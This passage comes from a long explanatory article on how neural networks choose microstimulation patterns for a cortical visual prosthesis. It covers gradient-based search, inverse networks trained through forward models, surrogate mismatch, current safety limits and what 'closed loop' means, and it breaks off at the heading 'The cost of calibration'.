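The steps get smaller as the error shrinks. A larger step size would speed up the search to a point, but above about 134 in this example, the search overshoots by more each time and never settles. Here one could skip the search and solve two equations for the two currents. A deep network generally has no such formula, so the computer has to search in steps.

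The answer also depends on the starting state. If *b* is (0.4, 0), channel 1 already has a response of 0.4 without stimulation, and the exact answer becomes about (23.3, 13.3) μA. Sending (27.8, 11.1) μA anyway would give a response of (3.4, 2.0), with a squared error of 0.16, about the same as stopping the original search after three steps.

### Ten to twenty seconds per target

DeepTech reports that the search took about 10 to 20 seconds for each target. A network with 1.2 million parameters should need only a small fraction of a second for one prediction, so the search probably took many steps, started from many different patterns, or both.

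The researchers could prepare stimulation patterns for 50 targets in 8 to 17 minutes, which is fast enough for an experiment but far too slow to keep up with a camera that captures many images a second. They also trained a second network that proposes a pattern almost instantly.

The delay also makes it harder to use the starting state. If the search begins only after the array has recorded the pre-stimulation activity, that recording is at least ten seconds old when the current flows. *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* warns that a system that adapts to brain activity may do no better than preset patterns if its delay is longer than the period over which brain activity is predictable. The accounts of the *Neuron* study don't explain how the teams handled this. The teams may have prepared patterns for a typical state. A slow search could still correct for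 changes that last minutes or days, but not for those that come and go within a second.

### Targets that no stimulation can produce

In the two-electrode example, with *b* = (0, 0), the response on channel 2 can't be less than 40% of the response on channel 1. Electrode 1 adds 0.04 to channel 2 for every 0.10 it adds to channel 1, and electrode 2 acts mostly on channel 2. No stimulation can therefore produce a target of (3, 0.5). Solving the equations gives −9.7 μA for electrode 2, but the current can't be below zero. However long the search runs, the best it can find is 27.6 μA through electrode 1 alone, which gives about (2.8, 1.1) and a squared error of 0.42.

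In *Control of cortical population activity with patterned microstimulation*, Barzon, De and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of limit in the prefrontal cortex of macaques. They delivered random sequences of pulses through several electrodes, recorded the responses and worked out which states of activity the stimulation could reach. These states overlapped substantially, but not completely, with those the cortex produced by itself. Stimulation could also push activity outside its natural range.

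A visual prosthesis with 96 electrodes may be unable to reproduce the activity that a real image would have evoked, though that might be the obvious target. A response that the array recorded after an earlier stimulation is a safer target, since the cortex has produced it at least once. It is also easier to reproduce, so success with such targets would be weak evidence that the method can reproduce the activity of natural sight.

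### Searches that stop too early

For a linear model, the squared error is bowl-shaped, so a search with small enough steps reaches the lowest error from any starting point. Barzon and colleagues, who benefited from this, used weak currents and found that the response to several electrodes was close to the sum of localised effects, with a modest influence from earlier pulses. Their linear method could therefore steer the activity accurately, which is evidence that a deep network isn't always necessary, at least for weak stimulation in that part of the brain.

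A deep network's error can have several dips of different depths, and the search may end in a shallow one, called a local optimum. The search can also stall where the error is flat. For example, if the neurons near an electrode respond only above 30 μA and the search starts at 20 μA, a slight change in current doesn't change the prediction. The gradient for that electrode is therefore zero, so its current stays at 20 μA, even if 40 μA would have been ideal.

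Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, give a simple example. They trained a small network to reproduce a sine wave between −π and π, then searched for an input that gives 0.6. The correct answers, about 0.64 and 2.50, are both in the right half of the range. Several searches that started there succeeded, but one that started in the left half got stuck. A search starting at −2, for example, would move left, away from both answers, because the sine there is −0.91 and rises towards the left.

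The usual remedy is to start the search from many places and keep the best result. Ren and colleagues always ran a thousand searches and ranked the results using the network's own predictions. A graphics processor can run the searches in parallel, so a thousand take about as long as one. A thousand searches took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on three small problems, such as aiming a projectile, and 46 seconds on a harder one with eight inputs and 300 outputs. The forward model in the *Neuron* study has many more inputs, and accounts of the study don't include the number of starts.

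### Patterns that work only in the model

The search looks for a stimulation pattern with a low predicted error. That error can be low because the pattern really would evoke the target response, or because the network's prediction is wrong. The search moves towards any mistake that favours the target, whereas random patterns run into such mistakes only by chance. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this objective hacking in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Accuracy on held-out random patterns may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on the patterns that a search selects.

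*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) points out that the risk is greatest where training data are sparse, and that the best solutions may lie in those regions. For a prosthesis, an unusual target response may well require a combination of electrodes that is rare in the training data.

Ren and colleagues ran into the problem when they repeated the sine-wave experiment. This time the network's curve happened to continue as a straight line on either side of the training range. Some searches ended outside that range, at inputs where the network's prediction was within about 0.1 of the target but the true error was 0.7. Running more searches wouldn't have fixed this, because the false solutions would still have ranked highly by the network's predictions.

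Their solution was to add a penalty for leaving the range of the training data:

$$L_{\text{bnd}} = \max\left(0,\ |s_i - \mu_i| - \tfrac{1}{2}R_i\right)$$

Here *μᵢ* is the average of input *i* in the training data and *Rᵢ* is the width of its range. If the currents through an electrode had ranged from 0 to 60 μA in training, with an average of 30 μA, then 50 μA would have no penalty and 70 μA would have a penalty of 10. Adding the penalty reduced the error in the sine-wave experiment to 0.004. In the projectile problem, it reduced the error from 1.39 to less than a millionth. In a robot-arm problem, where the error was already tiny, the reduction was only about ninefold.

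Such a penalty would offer limited protection in a 96-electrode array, because it applies to each electrode separately. If the random patterns had used five electrodes at a time, at up to 60 μA each, a pattern that sent 30 μA through all 96 would be within the range for every electrode but unlike anything in the training data. Its total current would be 2,880 μA, compared with at most 300 μA in training. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty works less well when the training data don't fill the whole range evenly. A limit on the number of active electrodes or on the total current would help.

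Another remedy is to retrain the model on the real responses to the selected patterns, as Minai and colleagues did. A false solution then becomes a training example that corrects the model. This approach takes more time with the participant and requires delivering some patterns whose effects the model has predicted badly, so firm current limits are even more important.

A 2019 experiment shows that a search can succeed even when the model is much less accurate outside its training data. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT used a neural network to control neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the monkey visual system, with images instead of electric current. They had trained the network to recognise objects in more than a million labelled pictures. They then showed the monkeys and the network the same images, and matched the recorded neurons to units in the network, 5 to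 40 neurons at a time. This gave them a forward model from image to neural activity, which they used to design new images.

One aim was to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the neurons were on average about 40% more active in response to the designed images than to natural ones. A harder aim was to activate one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, which the researchers achieved for most of the neurons they tested. The McGovern Institute's *Algorithms of intelligence* (2019) describes the images as looking like random groups of pixels.

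The model was nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to natural images but only about 54% accurate for the designed ones. That was evidently enough to drive a neuron strongly, since the experiment could succeed even if the model got the exact amount of activity wrong. Matching a target response requires more accuracy, because too much activity is also an error. The researchers didn't retrain the network on the responses to the designed images, though doing so might have improved its accuracy.

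More recently, *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* applied a related idea to electric current. The researchers used a model to select stimulation sites in the higher visual cortex of two macaques, aiming to influence the animals' choices in a recognition task, and they describe the results as promising. Because the target was behaviour, the model had to predict what the monkeys would do as well as how their cortex would respond.

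### Choosing single pulses for the retina

A search can avoid modelling combinations of electrodes. In *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation*, Shah, Phillips and colleagues (2024) used pieces of macaque and rat retina on a 512-electrode array. They stimulated one electrode at a time in rapid succession, so that the pulses would interact as little as possible.

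In the macaque experiments, the researchers first tested every electrode 27 times at each of 40 current levels from 0.1 to 4 μA, for a total of about 553,000 pulses. From the recordings, they estimated how likely each pulse was to make each cell fire. They then removed pulses that had no useful effect or activated distant cells through their nerve fibres, leaving a "dictionary" of 1,000 to 5,000 options.

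The target was an image, not a pattern of neural activity. Shah and colleagues had measured which part of the visual field each cell responds to, so they could estimate the image that a given set of spikes represents. At each step, the computer chose the pulse *c* with the lowest value of

$$\lVert v - W(p_1 + \dots + p_{t-1} + p_c) \rVert^2 + V_c$$

where *v* is the target image, *p* is the expected number of spikes in each cell after a pulse, and *W* converts spikes into an image. *V* is higher for pulses with less predictable effects, so the computer favours reliable ones. It also skipped pulses that would activate cells still recovering from a recent pulse.

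Computer scientists call this a greedy method because it takes the best next step without planning ahead. Shah and colleagues calculated that the best possible selection from the same dictionary would have reduced the error by less than 10%, while controlling every cell independently would have reduced it by more than 40%. The main obstacle was that many pulses activated several cells at once, so more selective pulses would have helped much more than a better search.

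The researchers calculated those figures from the recorded responses. In a direct test on rat retina, they delivered sequences of 171 to 288 pulses for each of 20 checkerboard images and recorded the resulting spikes. The reconstructed images captured much of the pattern but were less accurate than the calculations had predicted, either because the tissue had changed since the first measurements or because the pulses were not fully independent. The pulses were 3 milliseconds apart to make the spikes easier to detect, so a typical sequence took about two thirds of a second. The method assumes that the brain adds up everything that arrives within a few tens of milliseconds, which researchers can't check in isolated retina.

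The same approach would be difficult to use in the visual cortex. A retinal pulse lasted 0.15 milliseconds and typically produced a single spike, whereas a standard stimulus in the 2021 case was a train of pulses lasting a sixth of a second. Hundreds of these trains can't follow one another quickly enough to merge into one image. Testing 96 electrodes as thoroughly as Shah and colleagues tested theirs would also take about 104,000 stimulations, more than 16 times as many as the *Neuron* teams recorded in 26 days.

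## A second network that proposes stimulation directly

The gradient-based search takes 10 to 20 seconds to find a stimulation pattern for each target. In that time, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would take another 300 to 600. Someone walking down a corridor would be shown a place they had already left. The teams therefore also trained an inverse network, a second neural network that takes a target response and outputs a stimulation pattern in one pass.

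### Fast enough for a camera

The inverse network needs about 50 microseconds per pattern and is slightly less accurate than the search, according to DeepTech. The ratio of the two times is

$$\frac{10\ \text{s}}{50\ \mu\text{s}} = 200{,}000 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{20\ \text{s}}{50\ \mu\text{s}} = 400{,}000$$

The network is this much faster because most of the computation happens during training. A search starts from scratch for each target, repeatedly predicting and adjusting. An inverse network goes through a similar cycle for thousands of targets during training, and its parameters retain the result. After that, a new target needs only one pass through the layers.

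The ratio covers only the calculation, not the time needed to stimulate the cortex and record its response. A standard pulse train in the 2021 case lasted a sixth of a second, more than 3,000 times as long as the network's 50 microseconds. Other parts of a camera system also take time. *Gaze Compensation as a Technique for Improving Hand–Eye Coordination in Prosthetic Vision* describes a virtual reality headset that took 50 to 61 milliseconds to display a change in the camera image. An extra 50 microseconds would lengthen that delay by about 0.1%.

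A fast network could also make better use of the cortex's starting state, because the recording of that state would still be recent when stimulation began. But DeepTech mentions only the target response as an input. A network that received only the target would have to output the same currents for every starting state, although the earlier two-electrode example needed different currents for different starting states.

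Searching can be quick too, if the forward model is simple. In *Training-Free Stimulus Encoding for Retinal Implants via Sparse Projected Gradient Descent*, Konermann, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a linear model of simulated retinal implants to search for stimulation patterns. The search took about 7 milliseconds with 225 electrodes, and about 150 milliseconds with 10,000, to match the image quality of ordinary downsampling, which shrinks the picture to fit the electrode grid. The much better images they report came after 10,000 search steps, which would take about 4.4 seconds for 225 electrodes at the speed they measured.

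Konermann and colleagues suggest starting each search from the previous picture's pattern, because consecutive pictures are usually similar. A prosthesis could also start from the inverse network's output and use any spare milliseconds for a few steps of search.

### When several patterns give the same response

An inverse network can be trained by reversing the recorded examples, so that the response is the input and the stimulation pattern that evoked it is the correct answer. This method works badly when different patterns evoke the same response.

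Suppose that currents of (40, 0) and (0, 40) μA through two electrodes evoke the same response, and that each electrode needs at least 30 μA to have any effect. These numbers are invented. If both trials are in the training data, the network receives the same input twice, with two different correct answers. With the usual squared error, its average error for an output *s* is

$$L(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert s - (40, 0) \rVert^2 + \lVert s - (0, 40) \rVert^2\right)$$

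| Currents the network outputs (μA) | Average training error | What they evoke |
|---|---|---|
| (40, 0) | 1,600 | The target response |
| (0, 40) | 1,600 | The target response |
| (20, 20) | 800 | Nothing |

Training would therefore push the network towards (20, 20), which has the lowest possible error but evokes nothing. More generally, Ren and colleagues explain that squared-error training produces an average of the valid answers, and this average is usually not valid itself.

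Averaging would cause no problems in a linear model. In the earlier example, currents of (30, 0) and (20, 50) μA both gave a response of 3 on channel 1, and so does their average, (25, 25). Thresholds and interactions between electrodes cause the problems.

A 96-electrode array probably offers many such alternatives, since neighbouring electrodes tended to evoke similar responses in Minai and colleagues' monkey experiments. Random variation makes the problem worse because two patterns with slightly different effects can produce the same recording by chance.

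### Training through a fixed forward model

The solution is to judge the inverse network by the response its pattern would evoke, whether or not the pattern matches the one in the training data. This requires a forward model, which the engineers train or build first and then leave unchanged. Each step of training then runs as follows:

1. Give the inverse network a target response.
2. Enter the stimulation pattern that it outputs into the forward model.
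3. Compare the predicted response with the target.
4. Calculate how a slight change in each of the inverse network's parameters would affect the error, working backwards through the forward model.
5. Adjust the inverse network's parameters and leave the forward model's alone.

If *g* is the inverse network and *θ* its parameters, training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f(g_\theta(r_i^*, x_i), x_i) - r_i^* \rVert^2$$

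This version also gives the network the pre-stimulation activity *x*. In the invented example, (40, 0) and (0, 40) now both have zero error and (20, 20) has a large error, so the network needs to find only one of the valid answers.

Like the search, this training can stall where the gradient is zero, as it is at (20, 20). Training on many targets helps, because adjustments made for other targets also change the network's output for the stalled one.

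Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, proposed this kind of training for brain stimulation in *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (2018). He considered a device that would help someone move a hand after a stroke. Nobody knows which stimulation patterns produce the intended movement, so a network can't be trained on correct examples. Rao therefore added a second network, the emulator, which learns from recorded data how stimulation affects movement. The error in the predicted movement then passes back through the emulator to the network that chooses the stimulation.

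Ren and colleagues compared this approach, which they call a tandem model, with gradient-based search. On their hardest problem, the tandem model produced a thousand answers in 0.5 seconds and the search took 46 seconds, but the tandem model's error was about 38 times as large. The search had an advantage in that comparison because it could try 200 answers in the true simulator and keep the best, while the tandem model always gives the same answer for a given target. When there was no time for a search and only a few answers could be checked, the tandem model was consistently the most accurate of the methods they tested. It also needed the penalty for leaving the range of the training data, which reduced its error more than 300-fold on two problems.

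### The hybrid neural autoencoder

Two of the *Neuron* study's researchers, Jacob Granley and Michael Beyeler, had already used this kind of training for simulated retinal implants. *Hybrid Neural Autoencoders for Stimulus Encoding in Visual and Other Sensory Neuroprostheses* (Granley, Relic and Beyeler, 2022) starts from an image that a person is meant to see. An autoencoder normally has an encoder network that converts an image into a code and a decoder network that converts the code back into an image. In the hybrid version, the code is a stimulation pattern, and a fixed model of the patient's vision replaces the decoder.

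That forward model was a set of equations based on reports from people with retinal implants. It describes an array of 15 × 15 electrodes, each with its own current, pulse frequency and pulse duration, and predicts an image of 49 × 49 pixels. Nerve fibres run across the surface of the retina, so current at one point can activate cells further along a fibre and turn a round phosphene into a streak. The parameter ρ sets how far the effect spreads around an electrode, and λ sets how far it spreads along the fibres. Both differ widely between patients.

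The original equations were slow and did not let a computer calculate gradients. Granley and colleagues rewrote them as matrix operations, which made the model up to 5,000 times faster and let errors pass back through it.

The encoder has 1.4 million parameters, slightly more than the forward model in the *Neuron* study. Its inputs are the 2,401 pixels of the target image and the patient's values, including ρ and λ, so one encoder can serve many simulated patients. The pixels and patient values are combined by fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The encoder first outputs a current for each electrode, then uses those currents to help compute the frequencies and durations. Its last step sets any negative value to zero.

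To compare the predicted image with the target, the researchers used a loss with three parts:

$$d = L_{\text{MAE}} + \alpha L_{\text{smooth}} + \beta L_{\text{VGG}}$$

The first is the mean absolute error, the average difference in brightness between corresponding pixels. The second discourages abrupt changes in brightness, which helps phosphenes join up. For the third, the researchers entered both images into VGG, an existing network trained to classify photographs, and compared the activity in one of its later layers. This is a rough measure of whether the images contain similar shapes. The VGG comparison was of little use early in training, when the predicted images were almost random, so the researchers gradually increased its weight *β* while reducing *α*.

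The researchers tested the encoder on handwritten digits and compared it with the conventional method, which sets each electrode's current according to the brightness of the corresponding pixel. To measure how recognisable the resulting images were, they used a separate network that correctly identified 99% of the original digits. Across simulated patients with randomly chosen values of ρ and λ, this network's accuracy on the encoder's images was 94.0% of its accuracy on the originals, compared with 63.6% for the conventional method. The mean absolute error was 0.120 for the encoder and 0.596 for the conventional method.

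On segmented photographs of household objects and people, the encoder's error was about half that of the conventional method (0.141 against 0.283), but much of the detail was lost. Granley and colleagues attribute the loss of detail mainly to the small number of electrodes, since images improved when they simulated denser arrays.

Part of the conventional method's large error probably came from excess brightness where big phosphenes overlapped, so turning down all the currents might have narrowed the gap. More importantly, the researchers trained and tested the encoder with the same forward model, so the results show that it could invert that model but do not show that a blind person would recognise the digits.

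The choice of loss greatly affected how recognisable the digits were. An encoder trained only on the mean absolute error had a 9% lower error by that measure than the one trained on all three parts of the loss. But its digits were disconnected, and their recognisability score was 77.6%, compared with 99.0% for the other encoder. The squared difference between two patterns of cortical activity could be similarly misleading if only some differences affect what a person sees.

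The encoder needed 1.2 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor and 4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. DeepTech's figure for the *Neuron* network is 50 microseconds, 24 times faster than the encoder on a graphics processor. That figure may be an average over a large batch of patterns that a graphics processor handled at once. A single pattern would then take longer, but even 4 milliseconds is much less than the 33 milliseconds between pictures.

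### A simulator for the visual cortex

Phosphenes from the visual cortex need a different forward model. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* (van der Grinten, de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues, 2024) presents one built from published studies of people and monkeys. Like Fine and Boynton's virtual patient, the model uses a map of the primary visual cortex to place each phosphene. A computer can calculate gradients through every step, so an encoder can train on the simulated result.

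For a current *I* in microamperes, the simulator assumes that an electrode activates a patch of cortex with a diameter of

$$D = 2\sqrt{I/675}\ \text{mm}$$

A current of 40 μA activates a patch about 0.49 mm across, and 120 μA one about 0.84 mm across. The simulator calculates the phosphene's size by dividing this diameter by the length of cortex that serves one degree of the visual field at that point. It also gives each electrode its own threshold and makes phosphenes dimmer after repeated stimulation. The researchers fitted the thresholds to data from the 2021 case. On parts of those data left out of the fit, the model explained about 84% of the variation in how often the woman saw a phosphene.

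Van der Grinten and colleagues put the simulator between two networks for training. The first converted a picture into currents, and the second tried to reconstruct the picture from the simulated phosphenes. Granley and colleagues had criticised an earlier system of this type because the second network can learn to correct the first one's mistakes, so a good reconstruction doesn't mean that a person could make sense of the phosphenes. Van der Grinten and colleagues reduced this risk by also rewarding similarity between the phosphenes and the original picture.

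With no limit on the current, the first network learned to use more than 2,000 μA for bright areas, over 15 times the highest threshold in the 2021 case. The researchers then restricted the current to ten levels between 0 and 128 μA. Because fixed levels make the gradient zero almost everywhere, they used the real levels to simulate phosphenes and a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. The second network could still reconstruct the pictures, although the phosphenes were smaller and dimmer.

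Those tests used 1,000 simulated phosphenes. With 60 electrodes from a 10 × 10 array, the system produced a distinct shape for each letter, but the letters were hard to recognise. Van der Grinten and colleagues did not test any of the patterns in patients.

By default, the simulator treats electrodes as independent and adds up their phosphenes. This assumption is doubtful for an array with electrodes 0.4 mm apart, since even at 40 μA neighbouring electrodes would activate overlapping patches of cortex. When the researchers tried a version in which current leaked between active neighbours, the network used more neighbouring electrodes together, apparently because the leak improved its results. An encoder trained on a wrong assumption about interactions would therefore choose the wrong electrodes but still score well in the simulator.

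A stimulation pattern can be unsafe even when each electrode stays within its own limit. *Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested retinal encoders and this 60-electrode cortical one by repeatedly altering input images and checking the output against safety limits. The cortical limits were 30 active electrodes and a total current of 3.6 milliamperes, whereas 60 electrodes at 128 μA each would carry 7.7 milliamperes. The tests found many kinds of unsafe pattern, including some that conventional testing did not effectively reveal.

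An implant's own safeguards would normally block or reduce such stimulation, but then the person would receive a different pattern from the one the encoder chose. *End-to-end learning of safe stimulation parameters for cortical neuroprosthetic vision* (2025) instead builds biological and hardware limits into the training.

### When the forward model comes from recordings

The teams in the *Neuron* study could have used their forward model to train the inverse network in the same way. Granley and Beyeler's earlier work makes it plausible that they did, but the available accounts don't confirm it. DeepTech reports only that the second network learned the reverse problem. Herrick and UCSB Computer Science describe the forward model and its use to find stimulation patterns but don't mention a second network.

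A forward model learned from a patient's recordings can include that person's thresholds and interactions between electrodes, while the simulator relies on assumptions about them. Training an inverse network through the forward model also requires no further stimulation, because the recorded responses can serve as targets and the forward model can generate more from made-up stimulation patterns. However, if the cortex changes and the researchers update the forward model, they also have to retrain the inverse network, whereas a search can use the updated model immediately.

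The targets also differ, because Granley and colleagues' encoder starts from an image and the *Neuron* network starts from a pattern of cortical activity. A camera supplies only images, so a complete prosthesis using the *Neuron* network would need another step to work out which activity should represent each image.

The greatest risk is that the inverse network learns to exploit the forward model's mistakes. Granley and colleagues tested this by replacing their equations with surrogates, neural networks trained to imitate them. They generated 50,000 simulated examples for each of four patients and used 80% of them for training. On the remaining 20%, the surrogates' images looked almost identical to the correct ones, with a mean absolute error between 0.008 and 0.019. They then trained an encoder through each surrogate and entered the encoder's stimulation patterns into the original equations.

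| Simulated patient (ρ, λ in μm) | Conventional method | Encoder trained through the original equations | Encoder trained through the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 100 | 90.3% | 98.1% | 53.8% |
| 150, 1,500 | 78.1% | 89.3% | 30.7% |
| 800, 100 | 34.8% | 95.9% | 19.9% |
| 800, 1,500 | 28.8% | 94.8% | 18.1% |

The percentages are the recognisability scores for handwritten digits. For every patient, the encoder trained through the surrogate did worse than the conventional method, even though the surrogate was very accurate on held-out examples. The encoder's patterns often produced the right image in the surrogate but a very different one in the original equations. The mismatch was larger at extreme settings, such as a very high frequency with a low current. Granley and colleagues could not recommend the method with a surrogate unless the forward model was simple or the range of possible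 stimuli was small.

The *Neuron* teams had 6,302 noisy recordings, far fewer than the 40,000 noise-free examples behind each surrogate, but their array had 96 electrodes instead of 225. If they varied only the currents, their network also had fewer ways to reach extreme combinations than one that could also change the frequency. Granley and colleagues could expose the surrogate's mistakes by running the original equations. No such equations exist for a living cortex, so the only way to find out whether a pattern works is to deliver it and record the response.

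## Testing the chosen stimulation in the participant

For each test, the researchers started with a target response and a pattern computed to produce it. They delivered the pattern to the participant through the array, recorded the evoked response and compared it with the target.

Herrick and UCSB Computer Science both report that the model's patterns reproduced the targets more accurately and with less current than patterns from other methods. The two articles come from the same university, and neither gives the size of the improvements.

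### Why delivering the patterns is a harder test

A model can predict stored recordings well even if it has learned little about the effects of stimulation. Because activity carries over from one moment to the next, a network that only learned to repeat the pre-stimulation activity might predict much of the evoked response. It would be useless for choosing currents, since it would predict the same response to every stimulation pattern. Testing two methods on the same targets under the same conditions avoids this problem, because the method that produces responses closer to the targets must have chosen better currents.

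Delivering the patterns to the participant also shows whether the forward model's errors led to poor choices of stimulation, as the surrogates' errors did in Granley and Beyeler's retinal simulations. The model's patterns outperformed the alternatives, so its errors can't have been very damaging, at least for the targets the researchers tried.

If the targets were earlier recordings that still contained some stimulation artefact, a pattern could score well partly by reproducing that artefact, even when the researchers deliver it to the participant.

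### How much better, and better than what?

UCSB Computer Science compares the model with "conventional approaches", Herrick with "the other approaches" and DeepTech with earlier methods, but none of them names a method. This matters because random patterns would be easy to beat, while a linear model fitted to the same recordings would be much harder, as would repeating the recorded pattern that had come closest to the target.

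The two-electrode example shows how one weakness in a comparison method could explain both results. Suppose the method treats electrodes like pixels, as if electrode 1 affected only channel 1 and electrode 2 only channel 2. For a target response of (3, 2), it would send 3 / 0.10 = 30 μA through electrode 1 and 2 / 0.08 = 25 μA through electrode 2. But each electrode also affects the other channel, so the actual response would be (3.5, 3.2).

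| Method | Currents (μA) | Total current (μA) | Response | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes as pixels | (30, 25) | 55 | (3.5, 3.2) | 1.69 |
| The same, turned down by a quarter | (22.5, 18.8) | 41.3 | (2.6, 2.4) | 0.30 |
| Full model | (27.8, 11.1) | 38.9 | (3.0, 2.0) | 0 |

The pixel method overshoots, so it is less accurate and uses more current than it needs. Reducing all its currents by a quarter removes more than 80% of the error and most of the extra current. So it matters a great deal whether the researchers tuned the other methods in this way, but the accounts don't cover this.

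They also omit the number of targets, the number of trials per target and the size of the difference in accuracy. Even the size would be hard to interpret without knowing how much responses vary when the same pattern is repeated. Suppose this variation adds 0.5 to the average squared error, while poorly chosen currents add 0.3 with one method and 0.1 with another. The second method lowers the total error by only 25%, from 0.8 to 0.6, even though it removes two thirds of the error caused by poorly chosen currents.

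It is also unclear whether the researchers mixed the methods within each session. If they tested the methods on different days, a change in the cortex could have looked like a difference between methods. The accounts do not specify whether the tested patterns came from the gradient-based search, the inverse network or both.

### Why less current is better

The most direct evidence that stimulation can kill neurons comes from animals. In *Configuring intracortical microelectrode arrays and stimulus parameters to minimize neuron loss*, McCreery, Han and colleagues (2021) stimulated the cortex of cats for seven hours a day over 20 days. Each pulse had two opposite phases of 0.2 milliseconds, and the charge in each phase was the current multiplied by that time. A charge of 2 nanocoulombs (nC) per phase, or 10 μA, caused minimal neuron loss, while 8 nC, or 40 μA, killed 20–50% of the neurons within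 a quarter of a millimetre of the electrode.

The damage depended much more on the charge per phase than on how concentrated the charge was at the electrode's surface. McCreery and colleagues think that keeping the neurons active for so long may have caused the damage. In two cats that received more than 2 nC, evoking a response also took more charge after the 20 days than before. In a prosthesis, higher currents could make the cortex less responsive, which would then require still higher currents.

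The cats received far more stimulation than the participant probably did. At 50 pulses a second for 140 hours, each stimulated electrode delivered about 25 million pulses. If each of the 6,302 recorded stimulations in the *Neuron* study was a train of 50 pulses lasting a sixth of a second, as in the 2021 case, the participant received about 315,000 pulses in total, over less than 18 minutes of stimulation. Downing and colleagues used a limit of 20.4 nC per electrode for the cortex, which they call conservative, though it is more than twice the charge that killed neurons in the cats. A limit that is reasonable for short experiments may not be safe for an implant that runs all day.

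Results in monkeys are more reassuring. *Effects of central nervous system electrical stimulation on non-neuronal cells*, a review, describes an experiment that applied currents of 10–100 μA for four hours a day, five days a week, over six months. The tissue was considerably damaged, but the researchers detected no extra damage from the stimulation. The original report, *The effects of chronic intracortical microstimulation on neural tissue*, also reported no detectable loss of fine motor control.

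Seizures are the more immediate danger. Of 40 people known to have received implants in the visual cortex, eight had seizures caused by stimulation, and one of the seizures was fatal, according to *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing*. One participant who had a seizure had 38 penetrating electrodes, so the lower currents these electrodes use don't remove the risk.

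Less current also activates less tissue. In van der Grinten and colleagues' simulator, the activated area is proportional to the current. With electrodes 0.4 mm apart, the activated areas around neighbouring electrodes would stop overlapping below about 27 μA. The electrodes would then interfere with each other less, and the designer could control smaller groups of neurons.

How much of this applies to the *Neuron* result depends on whether "less current" means less in total or less at each electrode, which the accounts don't specify. One electrode at 80 μA uses less current in total than five at 20 μA, but it delivers four times as much charge at a single point. The total matters for the hardware and probably for seizures, while the cat experiments suggest that the charge at each electrode matters for the neurons beside it.

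### Did the teams close the loop?

UCSB Computer Science's headline is that AI "closed the loop" on a vision implant. Engineers disagree about how much feedback makes a system closed-loop. A system can use recordings in at least three ways:

- It can choose each pattern using the activity recorded just beforehand.
- It can correct a pattern after seeing the response that the pattern evoked.
- It can update its model as the cortex changes.

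The difference shows up if, for example, electrode 1 in the two-electrode example becomes 20% less effective after training while the activity before each pulse stays the same. For a target of (3, 2), the model still chooses (27.8, 11.1) μA, but those currents now produce a response of (2.44, 1.78).

| Use of the recordings | What happens in the example | In accounts of the *Neuron* study? |
|---|---|---|
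| Choosing from the activity beforehand | Sends (27.8, 11.1) again and misses by the same amount | Yes |
| Correcting after each response | Sends (33.3, 11.1) next and gets (2.89, 1.96) | No |
| Updating the model | Learns that electrode 1 is weaker and adjusts for every later target | No |

Correction uses the old model to calculate how much more current would make up the shortfall, which reduces the error to a fifth of its size on the next attempt. This helps when a target recurs, but less when a camera supplies a new one every fraction of a second. Correcting too strongly after a single response would also mean adjusting the current in response to random variation. Updating the model helps with new targets too, but identifying which electrode has changed requires responses to several different patterns.

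Herrick and UC Santa Barbara report that recording resting activity allowed the model to adjust the pattern to the brain's current state. This supports the first kind of feedback, although the search was probably too slow to follow rapid changes. None of the accounts gives the accuracy the teams would have lost without the resting activity. Past evoked responses were also essential for training the model, but this is different from reacting to the latest response.

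Minai and colleagues' OMiSO, by contrast, also updated its inverse network during the session. The network became more likely to choose electrodes that had brought the activity close to the target and less likely to choose the others.

Whether "closed the loop" is a fair description depends on the definition. Fabrizio Grani, one of the *Neuron* study's first authors, used a broad definition in an earlier article with Fernández, *Toward a personalized closed-loop stimulation of the visual cortex* (Grani, Soto-Sánchez and colleagues, 2022). That definition includes systems that wait for a brain state in which stimulation works better. In *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026) call such systems open-loop unless they also adjust their settings in response to the outcome.

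Humaidan and colleagues' system meets that stricter standard. They gave magnetic pulses to the motor cortex of 25 healthy people while an algorithm chose which of eight phases of a brain rhythm to target. After each pulse, the algorithm received a reward based on the size of the muscle response, and over 400 trials it increasingly chose the phase that had worked best. The *Neuron* teams closed the loop by Grani and colleagues' definition, but the available accounts don't show that they did so by Humaidan and colleagues' definition.

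In *new science advances paper brings us closer to restoring sight*, Fernández's laboratory, the Biomedical Neuroengineering Group, says the implant in its 2025 study continuously adjusts itself to the brain's responses in real time. The accounts of the *Neuron* study make no such claim, and DeepTech says future implants may need real-time adjustment.

### One man, one array, six months

One participant is enough to show that the method can work in a human visual cortex. Hundreds of trials in the same man could make researchers very certain of the difference between methods for him, but they would need more participants to estimate how often the method would work in other people, and very few people have these implants.

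This participant may also be unusual. His blindness came from a brain injury, whereas the woman in the 2021 case had a disease of the optic nerve. An injury could have damaged brain connections that would be intact in someone whose eyes or optic nerves had failed. His array also sampled only one small part of the visual cortex, and an array placed elsewhere in it might have been easier or harder to control.

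The trial was too short to show whether the method would keep working for years. DeepTech notes that the long-term safety and stability of the implant remain unknown. Grani and colleagues point out that electrodes tend to pick up fewer reliable spikes over time, while slower voltage changes that reflect many neurons are more stable. A forward model that relies on spikes could lose its inputs even if the electrodes still stimulated well.

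### The cost of calibration

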